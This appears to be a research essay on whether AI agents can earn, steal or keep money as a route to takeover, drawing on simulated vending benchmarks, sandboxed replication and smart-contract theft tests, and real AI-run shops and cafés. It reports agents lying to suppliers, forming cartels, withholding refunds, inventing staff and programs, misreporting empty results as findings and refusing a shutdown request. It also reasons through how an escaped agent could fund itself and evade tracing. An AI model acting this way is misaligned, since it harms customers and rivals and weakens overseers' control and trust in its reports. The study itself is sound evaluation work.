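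It also lied to suppliers. It got a 40% discount from one by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, according to Claude World, a website about the models. It had bought from their competitors, and it placed only one more order with them. In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later, Futurism reported.

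Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and had dropped the other forms of misconduct. Claude Fable 5 resumed some of them. The lab's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, creating "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain," and then dictate the competitor's prices. Of everything Andon Labs found, this plan comes closest to seeking power as well as money, because the agent wanted control over the competitor's later choices.

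Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six games. Claude also identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar deals anyway. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

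By September 2026 the models' behavior had changed again. Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged roughly those amounts for months, though it had used that supplier for only about three weeks. In another run it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35, after asking for that discount and failing to get it. The new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

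Andon Labs counted these lies more carefully than the headlines described them. Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

An agent told to do whatever it takes may take that as permission to lie, so the lies are weak evidence of what a model would do under ordinary instructions. But the wording doesn't make lying inevitable. By Andon Labs' count, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any of the models that did. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics. Lying helped some agents get discounts, but nothing in the results suggests that the most dishonest models make the most money. Models would rank quite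 differently by earnings than by willingness to deceive, so someone assessing the risk of takeover would want to measure both.

### Whether the models knew

At least some of the models seem to have realised that they were in a simulation. Manthorpe reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did. Claude Fable 5.2 had even read the paper about the test, and recalled that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier closed down, it suspected that the closure was staged, and it took customers' complaints to be part of the test. It was partly right, because Andon Labs had built such problems into the test.

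The suspicion appears to have cost the model money. 新智元 reported that it missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and that it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result, since the model also had trouble remembering things. But the case shows how a very capable model can get a middling score for reasons largely unrelated to its ability to run a business. If capable models often underperform like this, a low score is less reassuring about a model's ability to acquire resources.

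Knowing about the simulation could also make a model behave worse than it would with real customers. If it believes its customers are software, it may treat withholding a refund as a move in a game, much as an honest person will bluff at poker. But a model that suspects someone is grading its honesty may instead behave better than it would with real customers. It is unknown which effect is larger.

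The problem extends beyond vending machines to safety audits. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether the model treats these audits as tests. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for publishing little on how those choices changed. Without that information, nobody can correct a test result for the model's suspicions, which might have shifted the result in either direction.

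### What the simulation takes for granted

A great advantage of simulations is that researchers can rerun them with different models, which they can't do with a real shop's first year. Every agent in Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500 and faces the same rules, so Andon Labs could compare more than sixty models and draw a trend through the best of them. The benchmark is also decent evidence about coherence, because an agent can't turn $500 into $15,000 over thousands of messages if it loses track of its stock or keeps paying suppliers that cheat it.

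However, *AutoVend*, a benchmark from October 2026, criticizes tests that rely on final outcomes because a final balance doesn't show how an agent reached it. A low balance could come from bad prices, bad suppliers, late restocking or too much caution, and a developer would fix each of these differently. By the time *AutoVend* came out, researchers had also built simulations of online stores, a supermarket and a cross-border shop. Some of these score separate parts of the job or trace profits and losses to particular actions.

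The simulation's more serious limits as evidence about takeover come from what Andon Labs gives the agent at the start. The agent has a bank account, an email address, a storage room and a machine on a San Francisco street. It doesn't have to prove its identity to a bank or persuade an email provider that it isn't sending spam, and no payment company can close its account. Its instructions include the business idea. A formula generates the customers, so any machine with sensible stock and prices will sell something, whereas an agent in the real world can run a new website properly and still get no visitors.

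Refund requests are one of the few ways anyone in the simulation tries to get money back from the agent, and customers do little when it refuses. Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore count its unpaid refunds as pure savings. A real customer might ask the card company to reverse the payment, and after enough complaints the agent could lose its ability to take cards. Forming a cartel is also safer in the simulation, because no regulator reads the emails. The test may therefore overstate how profitable dishonesty is, and it provides little evidence about the second link in the argument, whether an agent can keep money when someone with real power objects.

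It is even weaker evidence about growth, because one machine's daily profit levels off once it is well stocked and well priced. Andon Labs estimates that daily profit at $206. Turning $500 into $16,484 in a year is equivalent to steady growth of about 34% a month, but one machine can't sustain that rate, which would turn $10,000 into $1 billion in a little over three years. *AutoVend* comes closer to testing growth, since it has agents run several vending sites and examines how their performance changes as the operation grows.

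A simulated business's profits also depend on how harsh its designers make the market. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of small businesses in a simulated economy, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. The researchers found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent used, and that the available ways to make the money back were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. Most of the leading models in Vending-Bench 2 never face that pressure, because they finish the year with many times their starting money.

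## Sandboxed tests of paid work, account set-up and theft

Every agent in Vending-Bench 2 starts with a bank account and an email address. An agent acting without an operator would have to get both, and then find a computer to run on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies these early steps with RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that breaks self-replication into separate tasks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes two tasks about resources: buying computing power from a cloud provider, and passing the know-your-customer checks that control access to financial services. Real checks usually require a new customer to provide an identity document, and often a live picture of their face, neither of which a model has.

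The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models, which AISI did not name, succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto a computer and keeping their access to it.

Models would likely do much worse outside the sandbox than these scores suggest, because the tasks are simplified. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside it. A simplified identity check can measure whether a model supplies the required information, but a real bank can also request a second document, telephone the customer, or close the account a month later. However, the results are more than a year old, and AISI warned that it may have underestimated the models because it often couldn't fine-tune them.

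An escaped agent would also have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. If it could start again after every failure, ten attempts would give it about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerted someone who shut it down, its chance would stay at about 13%. The average score therefore matters less than the consequences of a failed attempt, which sandboxed tests leave out.

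An agent may not need to pass an identity check if a person who has already passed one connects it to their account. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI models to financial services and sorted them by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The person usually keeps the login, so custody stays with a human.

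### Work that clients had paid for

An agent with an account still needs an income, and freelance work is an obvious source because agents can do much of it on a computer. OpenAI tested this in early 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. But software is only a small part of what freelancers sell. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) covers a more varied set of 240 projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis.

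The researchers got most of the projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, who sold them samples of finished work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed and the work the professional delivered. One job was to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company to fit a recorded voiceover. Half the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. A few cost over $10,000, and the 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total.

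An agent gets the project's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Human evaluators compare this with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which is good for a judgement about design.

In October 2025, the first scores were 2.5% for Manus, the best agent, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5, according to the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about twice the score of the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8.

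新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported an interim score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Even if the model had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6% and kept its lead.

Some of the rise came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would, and sent it back for revision. The result is still real, since anyone trying to earn money with an agent could do the same, but comparing the old and new scores doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

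### Whether the work would pay for the computing

The scores give a rough test of whether an agent could fund itself. The average project is worth about $600, so an agent that completes 15.8% of them would earn about $95 per attempt. This assumes that the projects it completes are typical in price and that it earns nothing for the rest. The Center for AI Safety limited what each model could spend on a project, and chose limits that most attempts would not reach.

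| Model | Projects completed | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

If every attempt used its full budget, Opus 4.8 would break even and the other two would lose money. Actual spending was lower, so some of these models may already have been able to cover their computing costs on paper. But a few expensive projects raise the average. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would take in only about $32 per attempt.

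An agent could do better by choosing jobs that suit it. For example, it might learn that it is good at digital art and bad at transcribing music, and take only the art jobs. It could also seek bigger jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and a job that takes a professional 100 hours presumably pays more than one that takes five.

Income also depends on how carefully the client checks the work. In the architecture example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a client would discover only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety tested whether an automated judge could replace the human evaluators, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with the 6.25% that humans passed. A company that let software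 like this approve its invoices would have paid GPT-5.5 almost three times as often as it should.

### An employer's standard

A research organisation can set a stricter test by using work it knows well. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

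Despite the 65% result, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. When asked to run a pilot experiment on some AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty answers as an important finding about the models, so a client who paid for the experiment would have been worse off than one who got no report.

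Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

An agent doesn't need a high average score to earn money, though. Clients usually pay the full fee or nothing, so an agent that does 65% of every task may earn nothing, while one that does a single task well enough to sell can sell it repeatedly. Epoch had already dropped basic chart production from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and Epoch now partly automates that work. An agent's work on a particular task can therefore become good enough to sell quite suddenly, and this is hard to predict from an average score.

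### Finding a client and collecting the fee

The Remote Labor Index measures "dollars earned" by adding up the prices of the projects an agent completes, but nobody pays the agent. Before the agent receives a project, a client has decided to buy the work, agreed on a price, written the brief and sent the files. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required contact with other people, because they needed tasks they could repeat identically for every model.

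*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, covers the index and two similar tests. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness. But they don't think a high score would mean that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The tests leave out the parts of a job that bring in money, which an agent would need to support itself.

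The freelancers who contributed to the index give some idea of what those parts involve. They had verified Upwork accounts and had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs there, a record that new clients could check before hiring them. A new agent has no such record, so it would have to win its first jobs by charging low prices or borrowing an established freelancer's account. It would then have to ask sensible questions about vague briefs, handle requests for changes, and collect payment from clients who may pay late or dispute the bill. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial could write a website or a report well enough, but they brought in no money.

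The price might also fall. If a model can do a $200 job for $50 of computing, the client can rent the same model and keep the difference. Mazeika and colleagues measured this effect as "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of completing all 240 projects falls if each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can complete it. A rise in autoflation would help clients but hurt an independent agent, unless the agent had an advantage that doesn't come with the model, such as a trade secret or a loyal customer.

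### Theft from copies of real blockchains

An agent doesn't need a client to steal money. Theft is easiest to study with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules. No employee approves the payments, so a mistake in the program can let a stranger take the money. In November 2025, an attacker used a flaw in how the trading service Balancer rounded numbers to take more than $120 million.

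Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could take in this way. Their 2025 study, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research training programme MATS, used 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The researchers gave an agent an hour with each contract on a private copy of the blockchain as it was before the theft, then counted the money in the agent's wallet. They ran no attacks on live blockchains.

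Together, ten models robbed 207 of the 405 contracts, for a simulated total of $550.1 million. This total is the study's least informative figure, because the models may have read about many of these thefts during training. The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 robbed just over half of those, for a simulated total of at most $4.6 million.

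Two contracts accounted for 92% of this money. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million total from one of them, while GPT-5 took only $1.12 million from the same contract because it exploited the flaw less thoroughly. This gap is a good reason to count dollars, since a test that counted successes would have scored the two models equally. But the totals also depend heavily on which contracts are in the sample. Without that one contract, Opus 4.5's total would have been about $0.2 million.

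The same problem affects the study's most alarming trend. The amount the best models stole in simulation doubled about every 1.3 months over the year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues expected this growth to level off, and it must, because agents can't steal more than the contracts hold. They also found that the size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, with no clear relation to the complexity of the flaw.

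### What each attempt cost

All 405 contracts had known flaws, so the first experiment could not show whether looking for flaws pays. To test that, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again on a copy. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together.

GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218, or about $109 for each flaw. The contracts came from six months of launches on one blockchain, and the researchers had filtered out those with less than $1,000 available to trade, so the agent could not repeat the search the next day and make another $218.

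But the computing needed for a successful theft fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the whole search became that much cheaper, it would cost about $1,000 and make a profit of about $2,700 from the same two flaws. Timing could change the result even more. One of the contracts would have yielded about $2,500 when the agent found it, but nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier.

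An agent working outside the sandbox would have had to take the money before other people did. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money from that contract, an anonymous hacker recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

The sandbox also helped the agents by giving each one a million units of the blockchain's own currency at the start of the main test, an enormous sum that a new agent in the real world would not have. This is an advantage in any theft that needs money to carry out. The starting balance was reasonable for measuring whether agents could exploit a contract, as the researchers were doing, but a test of resource acquisition should start the agent with almost no money.

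### Lawful and unlawful income

Lawful earnings probably understate what an unscrupulous agent could obtain, because the largest thefts bring in far more than paid work, even though the average returns look similar. GPT-5's search for contract flaws returned about $1.06 per dollar of computing, and Opus 4.8's freelance work would have returned about $1 if it had used its full budget. But the most that any agent could earn from the entire Remote Labor Index is $143,991, and Opus 4.5 took 24 times as much from one flawed contract in under an hour. A small chance of millions is more useful than a steady wage to an agent that needs a large sum once, to rent computers or pay people.

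Theft also needs fewer of the abilities that agents lack. An agent that steals doesn't have to find customers or build a reputation, and the money arrives in a wallet that it may control. A model that loses money in a shop trial may still be good at theft.

The researchers told their agents to steal, and most developers train their models to refuse such requests. This training gives some protection against a model acting on its own, but less against a criminal using one, because AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

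The usual reply is that stolen money is hard to keep. Blockchain transactions are public, so investigators can follow coins between wallets. The exchanges that turn coins into ordinary money check their customers' identities and can freeze deposits, and the issuers of some dollar-linked coins can freeze them in any wallet. Xiao and colleagues stopped measuring when the money reached the agent's wallet, so they did not test whether agents could keep it.

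Tracing would have to work very well to make theft less profitable than honest work. If an agent stole $1 million and the authorities recovered 95% of it, the agent would still have $50,000, more than twice the roughly $23,000 that Fable 5 would have earned from all 240 freelance projects before paying for computing. The agent might not need an exchange to spend the money, because some companies that rent out servers accept cryptocurrency directly.

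The better reply is that theft attracts more attention than poor work. An agent that does poor freelance work loses a client, but one that steals $1 million would have victims and investigators looking for it, and perhaps a developer who reads the logs and cuts it off. That risk matters mostly to agents that want to keep operating unnoticed for years. It would do much less to deter an agent that already had a copy of its own weights, needed the money only once and could spend it before anyone worked out who had taken it.

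## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

A shop is one of the easiest ways to let an agent handle real money, because customers pay willingly, whereas victims of theft want their money back. Andon Labs has let agents run shops since early 2025, starting with a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By the spring of 2026, its agents were managing a boutique and a café with human staff.

### Project Vend, phase one

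For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop made up of a fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. It was told to make a profit, given a starting balance and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock or inspect the shop, without knowing that Andon Labs was also its wholesaler.

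Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also started taking pre-orders for unusual items after an employee suggested it, and it refused requests for harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at charging for products than at finding them. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it replied that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept charging $3 after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once that month, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

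Discounts did more damage. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it let many other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also offered Anthropic's staff 25% off, which loses money on any item normally priced less than a third above cost. For example, an item that cost $2.40 and normally sold for $3 would bring in $2.25. When an employee pointed out that staff were 99% of its customers, Claudius said this was an excellent point and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

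The shop's net worth fell most steeply because Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop lost money over the month.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. An agent that can't reliably tell customers which account to pay is far from being able to keep money against anyone's wishes.

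On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day. It went back to work after recording in its notes an imaginary meeting at which the security staff explained that someone had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was human.

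Anthropic could not explain what set this off. It worried that if agents ran much of the economy, many of those built on similar models might go wrong at once for the same reason. The episode suggests that a model from early 2025 could not have carried out a long secret plan, since this one spent most of two days confused about what it was.

### Phase two

By December 2025, Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business had a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. However, the business had expanded before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

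Several of the new tools addressed failures from the first phase. The stock list now showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. A web browser let it check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, and a customer database kept track of orders. Claudius could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything for them. Anthropic withheld a tool for making payments, so Claudius always had to check with a human before buying.

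Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as Claudius's chief executive and set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. It ordered Claudius to seek approval for every financial decision and never to accept a margin below 50%.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. A refund costs the shop the full price of an item, which is more than a discount does, so the new policy may have cost more than the old one. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite having Cash as chief executive. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal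 transcendence" until the staff came in. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier when Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself.

Claudius and Cash failed to spot legal problems in their deals. An engineer asked Claudius to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the price had risen, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. This was an onion futures contract, which is banned in the United States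 under the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Cash cancelled the deal once another employee mentioned the law. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge. That was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Claudius could also lose track of who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Cash.

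These stories help show whether an agent could keep its money when someone objects. Claudius gave away money and authority to people who just asked for them, so it would have had little chance of keeping them against anyone who used lawyers or force.

### Better models or better procedures

Anthropic changed the shop's models, tools and instructions over the same few months, and acknowledged that there was no sharp line between the two phases. This makes it hard to tell why the shop improved. The cleanest way to find out would be to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools.

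Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, its instructions now had Claudius check the price and delivery time before answering. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but they were more realistic. Some of the improvement also follows directly from the tools, since an agent that can see what it paid for a cube is less likely to sell it at a loss.

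Andon Labs gives more credit to the models in its September 2026 essay "Why we built Pion", which technews (2026) summarised in Japanese in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*. In this account, the shop began making a profit as the models improved, and by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine profitably.

A better model was probably necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 made some of the worst business decisions on record in the summer of 2025, months after it had replaced Sonnet 3.7, so the first upgrade alone can't explain the recovery. Extra copies of the same model didn't help much either, because Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Both newer models were still too eager to please, which Anthropic traced to their training as helpful assistants.

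Claudius's customers, who were Anthropic employees, also got tired of pressing it for discounts, which would have raised its profit even if the software had stayed the same.

An agent working without an operator would have to write its own procedures, which Claudius never did successfully. But a good checklist is text, so anyone who wants a more profitable agent can copy one from a company that developed it through trial and error.

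### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents using six different models in the offices of AI companies and related firms. More than 500 people used the machines, and total sales passed $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

The worst losses would have come from a "happy hour" that Claude Sonnet 4 invented to increase sales. The agent priced everything at $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. Another customer ordered 1,000 of them, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, which left him with almost $49,000 in free credit.

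When someone asked whether the shop could afford this, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders, so the shop's accounts make the agent's decisions look far better than they were.

Human approval prevented other losses. Some people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell them MacBooks for $5 each, but a human had to complete the purchase and no order went out. A human reviewer also blocked an email the agent had written to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing the university's algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend.

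Nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found in these offices was an attempt to please a customer, whereas agents in simulations lied to suppliers to get better prices. GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts, and made up a name and technical details for the program. It didn't admit the lie even when an Andon Labs employee threatened to shut it down. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, made up a four-person pricing team with names and job titles, and later a safety inspection with a list of findings.

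Andon Labs also looked for signs that the agents were seeking power. The agents often tried to enter new markets and find more customers, as most business owners would. None tried to collect sensitive information about customers, refused maintenance or resisted shutdown. In one group, the two junior agents worked for months under an agent acting as chief executive without trying to get round its decisions.

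The chief executive's language was more alarming than its behaviour. When Andon Labs' staff took more than 30 minutes to deal with some refunds, the chief executive wrote page after page about its "empire" and a nuclear payment crisis, but it only created more notes and tasks in response.

Andon Labs told the agents that nobody else could read their notebooks, but read them anyway. If the agents believed this claim, the lack of scheming is somewhat more reassuring than it would be if they had known someone was watching. But models that would sell a car for $1 had little chance of gaining power even if they sought it, so finding no power-seeking in them is little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

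### Two newsroom trials

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius. To find new testers, Anthropic gave control of it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the set-ups from both phases. Anthropic acknowledged that the reporters found creative ways to get stock for free. They had an even stronger reason than office workers to make the agent fail, because failure would make a better story.

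Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs, was harder to fool. Its job was to buy supplies for people attending a conference in June 2026, and about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested it beforehand. It refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One editor used Claude to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior staff and presented the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too.

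It handled dozens of simultaneous requests less well. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

One of the journalists asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. This is weak evidence that an agent would resist its operator, because the journalist was a user of the service, and an agent that any user could switch off would be useless. In a proper test, Andon Labs would give the order.

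### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood and put an agent called Luna in charge of its staff, prices and stock. According to NDTV's *Andon Market*, Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease. The conference organiser AI Engineer notes in its profile of Andon Labs that the company, not Luna, signed the lease.

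Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers from an agent's mistakes but makes the shop expensive to run. At an assumed wage of $22 an hour, two full-time workers cost about $91,500 a year before payroll taxes. If those wages came out of the $100,000, they would use up most of it in the first year of the three-year lease. Andon Labs blames the shop's losses partly on rent and wages. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was still losing money but that its staff were happy.

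In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had written a lateness policy but had forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder. Only Andon Labs could legally end the employment, so the decision had no effect until the company accepted it.

News outlets treated the dismissal as a milestone, but Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. He admitted that writing about it helped the company.

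Luna's ability to hire people matters more for AI takeover than its ability to dismiss one. An AI system without a body would need people to carry things, sign for deliveries and open doors, and Luna found two who would do this for wages. But a human-run company backed the job offer and guaranteed their pay. An agent acting against its operator would have to recruit people without that guarantee, or pretend to have it.

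### Andon Café

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café on 18 April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Human baristas make the coffee and get their instructions from Mona over Slack.

Mona handled the paperwork well. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. When the café needed a barista, the agent read the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made the offers. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. RepliBench-style sandboxes usually simplify these steps. Mona completed them with real companies and officials, although it had the backing of a real company.

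Mona handled the daily ordering badly. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and canned tomatoes that none of the dishes used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona lost track of its earlier orders once they dropped out of the limited amount of text it could process at once.

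By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs that any new café would face. The gloves got the attention, but they and the napkins cost little. At that point it was still reasonable to think the café might recover.

In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue, leaving nothing to pay for coffee beans, wages or rent.

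The café had been much busier when it was new. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 visitors a day, many of whom came out of curiosity. They could chat with Mona and watch the café's balance on a large screen. Sales of $5,700 in about two weeks come to roughly $400 a day, or $5 to $8 per visitor. If customers in November still spent $8 each, fewer than 10 sales would bring in less than $80, which would not pay one barista for a full day.

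Many of the early customers seem to have come to see the AI, and Mona mostly failed to get them to come back for the coffee. Most new cafés lose some customers after the opening weeks, and November in Stockholm is a bad time for outdoor seating, but these factors probably don't fully explain a fall of more than 80%.

Andon Labs also lists a radio project beside the shop and the café among its real-world trials.

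### Who did what

Putting the six questions to the three longest trials gives similar answers each time.

| Question | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the starting capital? | The operators | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Who had the idea? | The operators chose a shop; customers suggested cubes and pre-orders | Andon Labs chose a shop; Luna chose staff and prices | Andon Labs chose a café; Mona worked out the details |
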